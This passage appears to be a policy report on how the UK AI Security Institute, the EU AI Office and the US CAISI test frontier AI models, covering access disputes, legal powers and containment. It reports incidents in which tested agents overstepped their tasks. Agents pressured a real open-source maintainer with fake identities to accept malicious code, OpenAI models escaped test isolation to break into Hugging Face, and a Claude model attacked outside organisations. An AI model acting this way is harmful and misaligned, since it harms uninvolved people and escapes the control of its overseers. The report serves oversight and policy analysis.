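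The committee sees the American experience with Huawei as a warning against acting late. Congress's intelligence committee called the company's equipment a threat in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace the equipment, though it could at least be physically located and removed.

Restrictions also hinder defenders. When OpenAI's models broke into its servers, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because guardrails prevented American frontier models from helping. A ban on GLM-5.2 would have taken the tool away from law-abiding companies like Hugging Face, but criminals would have kept their copies.

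A bad result is probably most useful for estimating how much time defenders have. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as a preparation period, in which organisations with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders for this purpose, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had access to comparable models. A hospital that takes a year to replace its old systems will not finish within a lag of 4 to 7 months.

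Attackers also don't need to wait for the best model. The House committee cites public reports that whoever breached several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026 used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. UK AISI estimated that one full attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 71 attempts with the weaker model for the price of one with the stronger. A government that tracks only the gap with the American frontier could miss the point at which a model becomes good enough to do damage.

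Speed is therefore important. *Red Lines* proposes that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of a major model's release, alongside alerts from CISA, the US civilian cyber security agency. That would be much faster than any of the assessments in these cases. UK AISI and CAISI needed seven days for a narrow test of K3, and CAISI's fuller work on GLM-5.2 came out 31 days after the release. Its assessment of GLM-5.3 appeared on 17 September 2026, roughly three weeks after Z.ai released the weights publicly.

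## Britain's AI Security Institute: lost access and a test that went wrong

When CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September 2026, UK AISI, its British partner, had just missed the release of one of the strongest American models. A week later, news broke that the White House wanted British testers to wait for other American models too. UK AISI could download the newest Chinese weights without permission, but to test a new Anthropic or OpenAI model before its release, it needed the company's agreement and now, it seemed, the American government's as well.

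### What Britain built

In June 2023 the British government department responsible for AI had one AI researcher. By May 2024 AISI had more than 30 technical researchers, and by its own count it now has over 100 technical staff, some of them formerly senior at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It had tested more than 30 frontier models by December 2025. The government put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became the institute, and Bloomberg describes AISI as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026).

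AISI still pays less than the companies it tests, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). It instead offers recruits computing power, a structure that it compares to a startup, and priority access to the best models. Losing that access could both limit what the institute learns about new models and give researchers who took a pay cut partly to work on them less reason to stay.

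The institute's most widely used product is probably Inspect, a testing tool it released as open-source software in April 2024. Inspect supplies the parts that most evaluations have in common. A tester writes the tasks and picks a model, and Inspect handles the prompts, gives the model tools, runs multi-turn conversations, and can have a second model grade the answers. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. Sharing a tool makes it easier for one institute to repeat another's test.

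AISI negotiated its access to closed models. In April 2024 it signed an agreement with its American counterpart to test models jointly and share access to them, and that autumn the two institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes how Anthropic and OpenAI worked with both institutes on their own safeguards in 2025 and gave the testers deep access to their systems. Google DeepMind expanded its research agreement with AISI in December 2025, and Microsoft signed one in May 2026.

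Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI cannot compel a company to share a model and that only legislation could change that. In August 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defended the voluntary system but did not rule out a legal duty, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

The voluntary system had worked fairly well until then. AISI found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, and developers that want this help may give more access than a statute could demand. For instance, they had switched off filters for AISI's testers, which ordinary customers cannot ask for. But a company can stop cooperating whenever its interests change or its own government pressures it.

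### The access dispute of autumn 2026

In early September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, to a limited number of American organisations. It did not submit the model to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. Anthropic said that it was working with the US government to widen access. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic, but did not address Mythos 5.1. In the same week, AISI tested OpenAI's new Astra model, which OpenAI rated as "critical" for hacking ability, so the problem then seemed limited to one company and one model.

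On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, as Kelly reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). President Trump met British Prime Minister Andy Burnham at the United Nations the same day. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg on 25 September. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had no access to Anthropic's model.

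The US government's reason was that it wanted to make sure US systems were secure before anyone shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This concern has some merit. If a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, every additional holder adds some chance of a theft or an accident until the software's owners have fixed those flaws, and AISI in particular runs models with their safeguards off.

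But the senior official who spoke to Politico also gave a simpler reason, quoted by Stan: "Because they're American companies". A company's nationality has no bearing on whether British testers can keep its model safe. AISI's accident in July, described below, would have been a better argument. British banks and hospitals also run much of the same software as American ones, so securing US systems first delays securing British ones. The official also said that this was the policy for every new frontier model, which is hard to reconcile with AISI's test of Astra three weeks earlier, unless American agencies had already finished with it.

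It is also unclear how voluntary the request was. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) describes an order, while most other reports describe a request. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* found a similar ambiguity in two programmes that give selected partners early access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. The difference hardly mattered for AISI, because Anthropic appeared to comply.

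On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision and American developers could again share models with AISI before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) treats this as a sign that the US is softening its position on international safety work. Butcher credits private lobbying by Narayan. The interruption is usually given as 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports, but for Mythos 5.1 the gap was more than a month.

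Narayan expressed gratitude, but he also planned to say in a speech the next day that the leading developers must strengthen their security and could not be left to regulate themselves. In the same speech, he planned to announce stricter rules on reporting AI-related breaches for companies that run critical infrastructure. Burnham had already promised at the United Nations to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue common safety standards. None of this gives AISI a right to test models, and the reversal allows companies to share them but does not require it.

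AISI has since had deep access to at least one new American model. On 1 December it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), about its hardest simulated network so far. Zero Energy has better defences than The Last Ones, the network that Kimi K3 attacked, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI ran the Astra models with their hacking safeguards disabled, which requires the developer's cooperation. This does not establish that AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra before the public did. AISI said it expected to test other companies' models in future.

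### An open model from a rival, a closed one from an ally

In July AISI published hacking test results for Chinese models with downloadable weights, and neither Beijing nor the companies could have stopped it. In September a friendly government delayed British tests by making a request to two companies. That government shares intelligence with Britain and had signed a testing agreement with it.

So the second premise of the argument, that testers can get access to the model, held for the Chinese models but not for the American ones, because the Chinese models had open weights and the American ones did not. Origin still mattered for closed models, since it determined which government could block access. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the 2023 founding paper, stated that the institute would consider open-source systems as well as those behind access controls. Three years later, its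 work on open models is the part that no other government can easily stop.

An institute that tested only open models would find out about each new level of hacking ability months late, after defenders had lost most of their time to prepare. It also couldn't measure the lag, because that takes results from both open and closed models.

Once a closed model is on sale, AISI can presumably buy access like any other customer. But it would get access only after release, and only to the version with filters on, which is a poor basis for measuring capability.

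### Ways to secure access

The most direct remedy is a legal duty on developers to submit new models for testing. This would probably have helped against an informal White House request, since a company can tell its government that British law leaves it no choice. It would help much less against a formal American order. In June, when the Commerce Department required a licence for foreigners to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a British duty to hand them over would have forced Anthropic to break one country's law or the other's. Anthropic would probably have obeyed the United States, where it has its headquarters, most of its staff and its weights.

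A duty would work best on a company with a lot to lose in Britain, such as Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. Even then, Parliament could require access to a model but would struggle to specify everything else a willing developer does for a tester, such as having engineers answer questions quickly and help AISI get the most out of the model.

Britain could instead make testing a condition of sale. This would require no power over anyone in California, because a company that refused would just lose its British customers. The European Union already has related legal powers. But Britain is a much smaller market than the EU, so the threat would be weaker, and if a developer withdrew, British businesses would lose the model while their competitors kept it. The condition would also not have applied to the case that started the dispute, because Anthropic was not selling Mythos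 5.1 in Britain.

The 2024 agreement with Washington already covered sharing access to models, and it did not prevent the September request. A binding version would require the American government to give up the discretion it had just used.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should depend less on early access. They want it to support a British industry of firms that test and certify AI systems, with Inspect as the common tool. AISI would help set the requirements for sensitive uses such as critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation service would certify firms that met them. They also want AISI to research neglected problems, such as how to identify AI agents and trace what they do, and to act as an honest broker between the two AI superpowers.

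This remedy is the easiest to start because it needs no agreement from abroad. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that widening AISI's mandate would need a political decision, and that the institute could overstretch its technical staff. A bigger problem is that certified firms, too, need models to test.

If Washington can keep a model from AISI, it can also keep that model from a private firm in London. The proposal would make AISI useful in more ways, but Britain's access to the newest closed models would depend on American consent as much as it does now.

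### The cyber test of July 2026

A government that asks for early access to dangerous models also has to show that it can handle them, and AISI had a serious failure of its own that summer. Between 25 and 28 July, AI agents it was testing acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives a candid account.

The institute was comparing an older simulated network with a new one. It tested seven models in 122 runs, telling the agents to break into the simulated systems and retrieve a hidden piece of data. It deliberately gave them internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and the developers' filters against hacking were off. In 10 runs, agents went beyond the task, and the institute recorded 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2.

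In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert.

Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from one of its 35 runs, or about 3%. That leaves nine runs for Mythos 5, or about 21% of its 43. These rates are poor estimates of how the models behave in general because most of the actions belonged to a single sustained effort and the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

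The set-up partly explains what happened. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task legitimately. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed. OpenAI (2026) adds that the instructions listed which networks were in and out of scope but did not explain what the agents could use the internet for. AISI had thought that models with alignment training would not need that explanation.

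The agents may have believed that everything they encountered was part of the game, though AISI could not at first say to what extent. AISI later replayed the scenario, and *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* reports that telling Mythos 5 the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. This makes mistaken belief a less convincing explanation for the attacks.

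On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the institute's systems, and the institute stopped every run within an hour of the alert. By then the activity had been going on for up to three days. The alert came from general network monitoring because nobody had built a system to watch the agents during the test.

The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and promised that, before resuming them, it would tighten control of internet access, monitor tests as they run, and review how it designs the tests and the environments they run in. It also said it intended to have METR, the private evaluator, review the incident. On 1 October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI announced that it had made the changes, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its testing. But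 the access dispute was still under way, so AISI could not test the newest American models.

OpenAI reported that Irregular, the private firm that also tested Kimi K3, had an accident similar to AISI's in the same month. Irregular had meant to keep its test offline, but a configuration error left it connected to the internet, and the name of a fictional target happened to match that of a real website. A model broke into that website, apparently by mistake. A tester can therefore lose control of a model without choosing to take the risk.

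### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

The most serious incident of that July happened at a developer, OpenAI. The company was running an internal hacking benchmark called ExploitGym on models that included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, according to Paubox's *AI Safety Institute discloses cases of models acting without authorization* (2026). The models got past the network restrictions meant to isolate the test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI later disclosed that the models had compromised four services in all, as Alspach reports in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

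This is a harder case for outside evaluation than AISI's accident, because any review at release would have come too late. Even a British law that guaranteed early access would usually apply only once a developer had a nearly finished product. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view. A testing institute would then have to inspect how a developer contains its own experiments as well as examine the resulting model.

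OpenAI has since moved its training and evaluation of frontier models into offline environments. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how OpenAI used its strongest models to attack the new defences. The models still found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet, which OpenAI could then address before it resumed frontier training. The engineering is encouraging, but outsiders have to rely mostly on OpenAI's account of how well it worked. European regulators have asked their own questions about these incidents.

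### Realistic tests and safe ones

AISI had a good reason to connect its agents to the internet, since an agent without a real attacker's tools may score below its full ability. AISI says the risk was acceptable with earlier models and that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. The trade-off gets worse with each generation, because the models whose full ability is most important to measure are also the most likely to cause harm during the test.

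Testers can lessen this problem by putting copies of the necessary tools inside the closed environment, or by allowing connections only to a short list of sites. They can also make the simulated network more realistic without connecting it to anything real, as AISI did with Zero Energy when it left out the planted route. These options take engineering time and cannot reproduce the whole internet. A model may also recognise more easily that it is being tested if nothing in the environment is real.

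Isolation is also a matter of degree. In April 2026 AISI reported on an agent it had placed in a closed environment on its research platform. Despite the initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

An evaluator must contain the model it tests and also guard against thieves who may try to reach the model through the evaluator. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts on the security of outside access for *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank. Hurel says the risks, from leaked trade secrets to attacks by state-backed hackers, "remain poorly mapped and inadequately standardised", according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report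 finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*. Google supported the project, and a developer has an interest in strict conditions for outsiders. But Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told the Guardian that the AI companies themselves could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models, according to Butcher. If he is right, shutting out a careful evaluator removes only a small part of the risk of theft.

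Common standards would let developers refuse an insecure tester without giving them an excuse to refuse every tester. Australia published a first version, *Securing AI testing environments*, on 12 November 2026. It tells organisations to work out in advance how an agent might misuse its tools, to give it few permissions and credentials that expire quickly, and to rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on instructions to the model or on the model's built-in safeguards, which is close to the mistake AISI made. But the guidance is only advice, and nobody has to show that they follow it.

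All this makes it harder for a country to build evaluation capacity from nothing. One obstacle is the cost of computing. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) notes that some frontier evaluations now use hundreds of millions of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. If one attempt took 200 million tokens at an illustrative $5 per million, it would cost $1,000, and ten attempts with each of seven models would cost $70,000. A small government can afford that, but it will find it harder to hire people who can build a secure test environment, watch it while the agents run, and shut it down within an hour.

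A new institute can start by downloading open-weight models and testing offline how they handle its own languages, what they refuse, and how easily someone can trick them. Inspect is free, and AISI has also released a toolkit for closed test environments and parts of its other research software. The more dangerous hacking tests could wait until the institute has its own containment, or it could run them with a partner that already has it. AISI's agents reached a stranger's software project even though AISI had been building its team for three years, with more money than any comparable body.

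## The European Union's legal power to test models sold in Europe

The European Union has less capacity to test AI models than Britain, which has one of the strongest testing teams, but unlike Britain it can make developers provide access. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act, a law the EU passed in 2024, has let the European Commission, the EU's executive, demand access to advanced AI models on the European market and fine companies that refuse. Developers' duties under the Act took effect a year earlier, but Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* explains that during that year the Commission could not investigate anyone, order changes or impose fines.

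### Which developers the Act covers

The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, whether it is based in Paris, California or Beijing. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current text, which defines placing on the market as first supplying the model in the EU, for distribution or use, in the course of a commercial activity, even if the supply is free.

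The strictest duties apply only to models "with systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes a model belongs in this group if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The Commission chose that number to capture the most advanced models, and estimated that training such a model cost tens of millions of euros.

Efficiently trained models can fall below the threshold. Moonshot's Kimi K2, a 2025 predecessor of Kimi K3, uses about 32 billion parameters for each token and was trained on about 15.5 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, which gives 6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.55 × 10¹³), or about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the threshold.

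But compute only creates a presumption, which a developer can contest by showing that its model's capabilities do not pose a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also add a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and can change the threshold itself. This approach is close to Heim and Koessler's idea of using compute as a first filter, but it works for a model like K2 only if someone has tested the model well enough to show that it belongs in the stricter group.

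A developer from outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU before it enters the market, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* explains. This gives the Commission a local contact, but not necessarily any assets to seize if the developer ignores a fine.

### What the Commission can demand

The developer does the first round of testing itself. activeMind.legal's *Article 55* requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming), and to assess and reduce risks from the model's development, sale or use. According to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the Commission's list of such risks includes hacking, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear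 incidents.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can then ask for documents and information. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows the office to evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough to judge whether the developer has complied, or to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after a formal warning from its scientific panel. Before evaluating a model, the office must consult a board of representatives from the member states. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about internal tests and safeguards before it asks for access.

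The AI Office does not routinely test each new model before release, whereas UK AISI tries to. The office can evaluate particular models under Article 92, but developers do not need to pass an evaluation before releasing a model.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the Commission adopted on 20 July 2026, lets it demand extensive access when it audits a model. This can include source code, model weights, the servers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it is running. It can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The developer must not slow the model down or restrict it in ways that would spoil the test.

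The Commission can also tell the developer to switch off any logging of the Commission's access. A developer that could watch the tests might learn the questions and tune its next model to them. Most outside testers have less access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that these testers have typically tested models through an external interface, without seeing the systems in which the developer builds and uses them.

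The Commission may also appoint independent experts to do the testing. It must consider any contract that an expert has had with an AI developer in at least the previous 12 months, though such a contract does not automatically disqualify the expert. The developer can object to the choice. Considering these contracts is sensible but could be awkward in practice, because private evaluators have mostly learned about unreleased models by working with the companies that make them. Some of the best-qualified candidates will therefore have the most contracts to declare.

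If the Commission finds a problem, it can use *Article 93* of the AI Act to request that the developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation found, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores such a request can be fined. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. Interim measures require both a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer broke the law.

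Article 101 of the AI Act caps the European Commission's fines at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% cap applies once turnover exceeds €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million, while a startup with a turnover of €50 million could owe up to €15 million, or 30% of its turnover.

The same cap applies to a company that refuses access for an evaluation. A developer expecting a terrible test result might therefore prefer to refuse and pay the fine. The Commission could still try to restrict or withdraw the model, since Article 93 does not explicitly require it to finish an evaluation first. The developer could challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

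### Outside evaluators in the Code of Practice

The Act requires developers to evaluate their models but does not require them to involve outsiders. That requirement comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025 that describes one way to comply with the Act. Charnock and colleagues quote the relevant appendix, which requires signatories to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. The Code makes exceptions for a model that is about as safe as one already assessed, and for a company that searched early but could not find a qualified evaluator.

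A company that does not sign the Code still has all the duties in the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that such a company can comply through "alternative adequate means". The company might argue, for instance, that its internal testing is good enough without an outsider, but it would have to persuade the Commission. Signing makes compliance easier to demonstrate, and the Commission must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, but it can still fine a company that signs.

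OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The Code lets developers choose and pay their own evaluators, so both careful and careless companies could meet its literal requirements. The AI Office's power to test models itself is most useful as a check on the developer's choice of evaluator.

### Forty people and a scientific panel

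The AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, when Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, answered a Polish MEP's question. Most had technical backgrounds, particularly in cyber security, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In late July 2026, The Next Web reported that the unit had 36 people. By either count, the unit is much smaller than UK AISI's technical team, which does not have to enforce a law.

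The Commission can buy some of the expertise it lacks. In 2025 it put out a tender worth about €9 million for contractors to help it model and test risks such as hacking, loss of control and biological weapons. That is less than a tenth of AISI's initial funding. The comparison slightly understates the Commission's resources because it pays its own staff separately, but €9 million is still a small budget for an agency that wants to run long hacking tests on several new models a year.

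The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of 60 experts to the EU's scientific panel on 1 June 2026. They serve two-year terms in a personal capacity and mostly work in universities, according to the Commission's *AI scientific panel*, so the panel is not a standing team of testers.

The Commission also appointed the panel's experts late, ten months into the year before its enforcement powers began. It had planned to rely on the panel's warnings during that year, according to *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

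The AI Office's right to test models is of little use without people who can do the testing, but the Office does not need to test everything. Developers have to run and document their own evaluations, and a few deep inspections a year could make them more careful about what they write down. Tax authorities, which have far fewer auditors than taxpayers, also rely on selective inspections. Inspections will only have this effect on developers if they believe that the AI Office would notice a misleading result, and it takes an experienced tester to spot that a model's score is suspiciously low.

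Private firms could do more of the evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues for a market of independent auditors, partly so that safety does not depend entirely on governments having enough expertise and agility. The Commission can already appoint such firms under Article 92, but it would still need staff who could choose a good auditor, judge its report and defend that judgement against a developer's lawyers.

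Containment is another problem, as AISI's accident in July showed. The AI Office would need a secure place to run a dangerous model, or it could send its evaluators to the developer. Charnock and colleagues favour working on site because evaluators can see sensitive systems under stronger physical security than remote access allows. The Commission's right to employee-level access would suit this approach well, but evaluators working on site would depend on a building and computers that the developer controls.

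Until August, the EU relied on goodwill for access to the newest American models. Pisonero Hernández reports that Anthropic had offered ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, access to Mythos, and that Virkkunen said access would become mandatory, where necessary, once the AI Office had its full powers. A legal demand with a deadline is stronger than the arrangement that failed Britain in September, but a formal American ban on sharing a model would probably defeat it, as it would a British duty.

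### The case against OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first test of these powers began with two accidents. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Virkkunen told the scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered external evaluation, how developers monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether developers run models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

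On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson said that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. This was the Commission's most prominent case, four months after it gained the power to evaluate models.

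A formal investigation would take time to lead to a fine, because the Commission would first have to send the company its preliminary findings, let it see the evidence, and give it at least 21 days to reply. The Commission would also have to show that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. OpenAI could say that it had restricted its models' network access and that they found an unexpected way around the restrictions. The Commission would probably answer that a company testing how well its models hack should have planned for that.

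The timing also helps the companies. The Hugging Face break-in happened in July, when the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet enforce them. The dispute may come to include whether the Commission can punish conduct from before 2 August. The Commission could avoid that question by looking at how the companies have managed the same risks since then.

### The research exemption

A larger dispute is whether the Act covers these incidents at all. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which broke the story, called this an open question. According to Bertuzzi's *Applicability of EU’s AI rulebook raises string of thorny questions* (2025), lawyers had been asking since at least April 2025 how the Act applies during development.

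The companies have a straightforward argument that the Act does not apply here. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it is placed on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. OpenAI was running an internal benchmark, partly on an unreleased model, which looks very much like testing before release. The Act also requires adversarial testing, so it would be strange for a company to risk a fine by doing it.

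According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The text of Article 55 supports this, because it requires developers to address risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. If the exemption covered everything that happens in development, the word "development" in the article would seem to be redundant. A company could reply that the duty covers the lasting effects of development on a model now on sale, such as a planted backdoor, and not an accident with a model that isn't yet on sale.

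The Commission has a stronger case for models that were already on the market, because the exemption for testing before release ends when the developer releases the model in Europe. OpenAI's test also involved GPT-5.6 Sol. If Europeans could already use that model at the time of the test, the exemption no longer applied to it.

Two other arguments for the Commission seem weaker. The first is that, under Article 2(8), the exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and a real company's servers were involved. But the Act defines such testing as trying out an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and OpenAI had tried to keep its models inside a closed environment.

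The other argument is about internal use. When a developer builds a model into its own product or service, the Act generally treats the model as on the market, except for some purely internal uses. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this exception does not cover models with systemic risk. A developer that uses such a model inside its own business could therefore have duties before any customer sees it. However, the Act's definition of putting a system into service for one's own use refers to use in the EU, and OpenAI's test ran in an American data centre.

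The Commission has asked whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU. Hugging Face is an American company, but it has French founders and an office in Paris. A European victim would make the case politically easier but would not remove the exemption for research. Other EU laws, such as those on personal data, apply even to exempt research.

The Commission can plausibly argue that its powers cover released models, but it is much harder to argue that they cover unreleased ones. If it loses the second argument, the EU will have strong powers over what companies sell but weak powers over what happens in their laboratories, where the most capable models spend their first months.

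### Developers that stay out of Europe

A developer that dislikes these rules can delay releasing its model in Europe or not release it there at all. Meta did something like this in 2024, when it refused to license the image-processing versions of Llama 3.2 to people and companies based in the EU. Its complaint was mainly about data protection, but a company could do the same to avoid an evaluation.

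A company that leaves the EU to avoid a test gives up a market of about 450 million people to its competitors. A short delay in releasing a model there may be acceptable if the developer uses the time to fix problems, though European defenders would be without the model while people elsewhere had it.

A company loses much less by staying out of the EU market when it does not plan to sell a model widely, as with Anthropic's limited American release of Mythos 5.1. If no European customer could use that model, Anthropic had probably not placed it on the EU market, and the Commission would have struggled to claim a right to test it. Governments have the most reason to examine models that developers consider too dangerous for general release, but the Act may not cover these models until they are generally released. An American criminal with access to such a model could still use it to attack a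 hospital in Madrid.

The EU would have difficulty enforcing its rules against a Chinese open-weight developer that has no office in Europe. The additional duties for models with systemic risk also apply to open-source models, so if Kimi K3 is one of them, Moonshot must evaluate it and appoint a European representative. If Moonshot ignored the Commission, the Commission could fine it based on its worldwide sales but might find no assets in Europe from which to collect the fine.

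The Commission has more influence over European companies that use such a model. Under its 2025 guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU market but a European company builds the model into a product for sale there anyway, that company counts as the model's provider and takes on a provider's duties. This closes a loophole, but a startup that downloaded someone else's weights has no training records and little chance of carrying out a serious evaluation of loss-of-control risk.

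Testing an open-weight model is simpler than enforcing a fine against its developer. The AI Office can download K3 or GLM-5.3 and run it on its own computers, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, without using Article 92. European buyers and public bodies could act on the results even if Moonshot never responded to the Office. To be useful, the Office would have to publish them within weeks of each release. A safety unit of about 40 people may struggle to do that while also preparing a case against two of the largest AI companies.

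## How the United States and China test models built at home

The EU's AI Office would have much less to do if it could rely on tests that the producing country had already run. Most frontier models come from the United States or China, and each government has advantages over outsiders in testing models from its own developers. It can call in the developers' managers, send testers to their offices and give those testers secret information about weapons. But a foreign government can use the results only if it can see and believe them.

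### CAISI's mandate and money

The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute in 2023. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI and turned it towards national security and foreign AI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan then gave it many jobs, including testing models, tracking foreign progress and writing standards. IFP, a Washington think tank, points out that the plan's recommendations have no legal force.

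CAISI can't compel companies to cooperate, but the main American developers do so anyway. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release, in addition to its existing arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026).

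CAISI does this on about $15 million a year. Congress provided $10 million for 2026, and the rest comes from a government technology loan. NIST as a whole received $1.85 billion, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), an appeal from members of Congress. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year and adds roughly 30% for overheads, contractors and computing. On those assumptions, $15 million pays for about 33 people, though CAISI's actual headcount may differ. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff.

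In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing evaluations while agencies carried out a new executive order. It was publishing again by 17 July, when it released a report on the Chinese model GLM-5.2. Reports on two more Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, followed.

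### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed that order on 2 June 2026. It gives the main role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications and protects government networks, and only a consulting role to the Commerce Department. The text, in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a process with three steps:

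1. Agencies develop classified tests of hacking ability and a threshold for concern.
2. The NSA's director decides whether a model crosses the threshold, which makes it a "covered frontier model".
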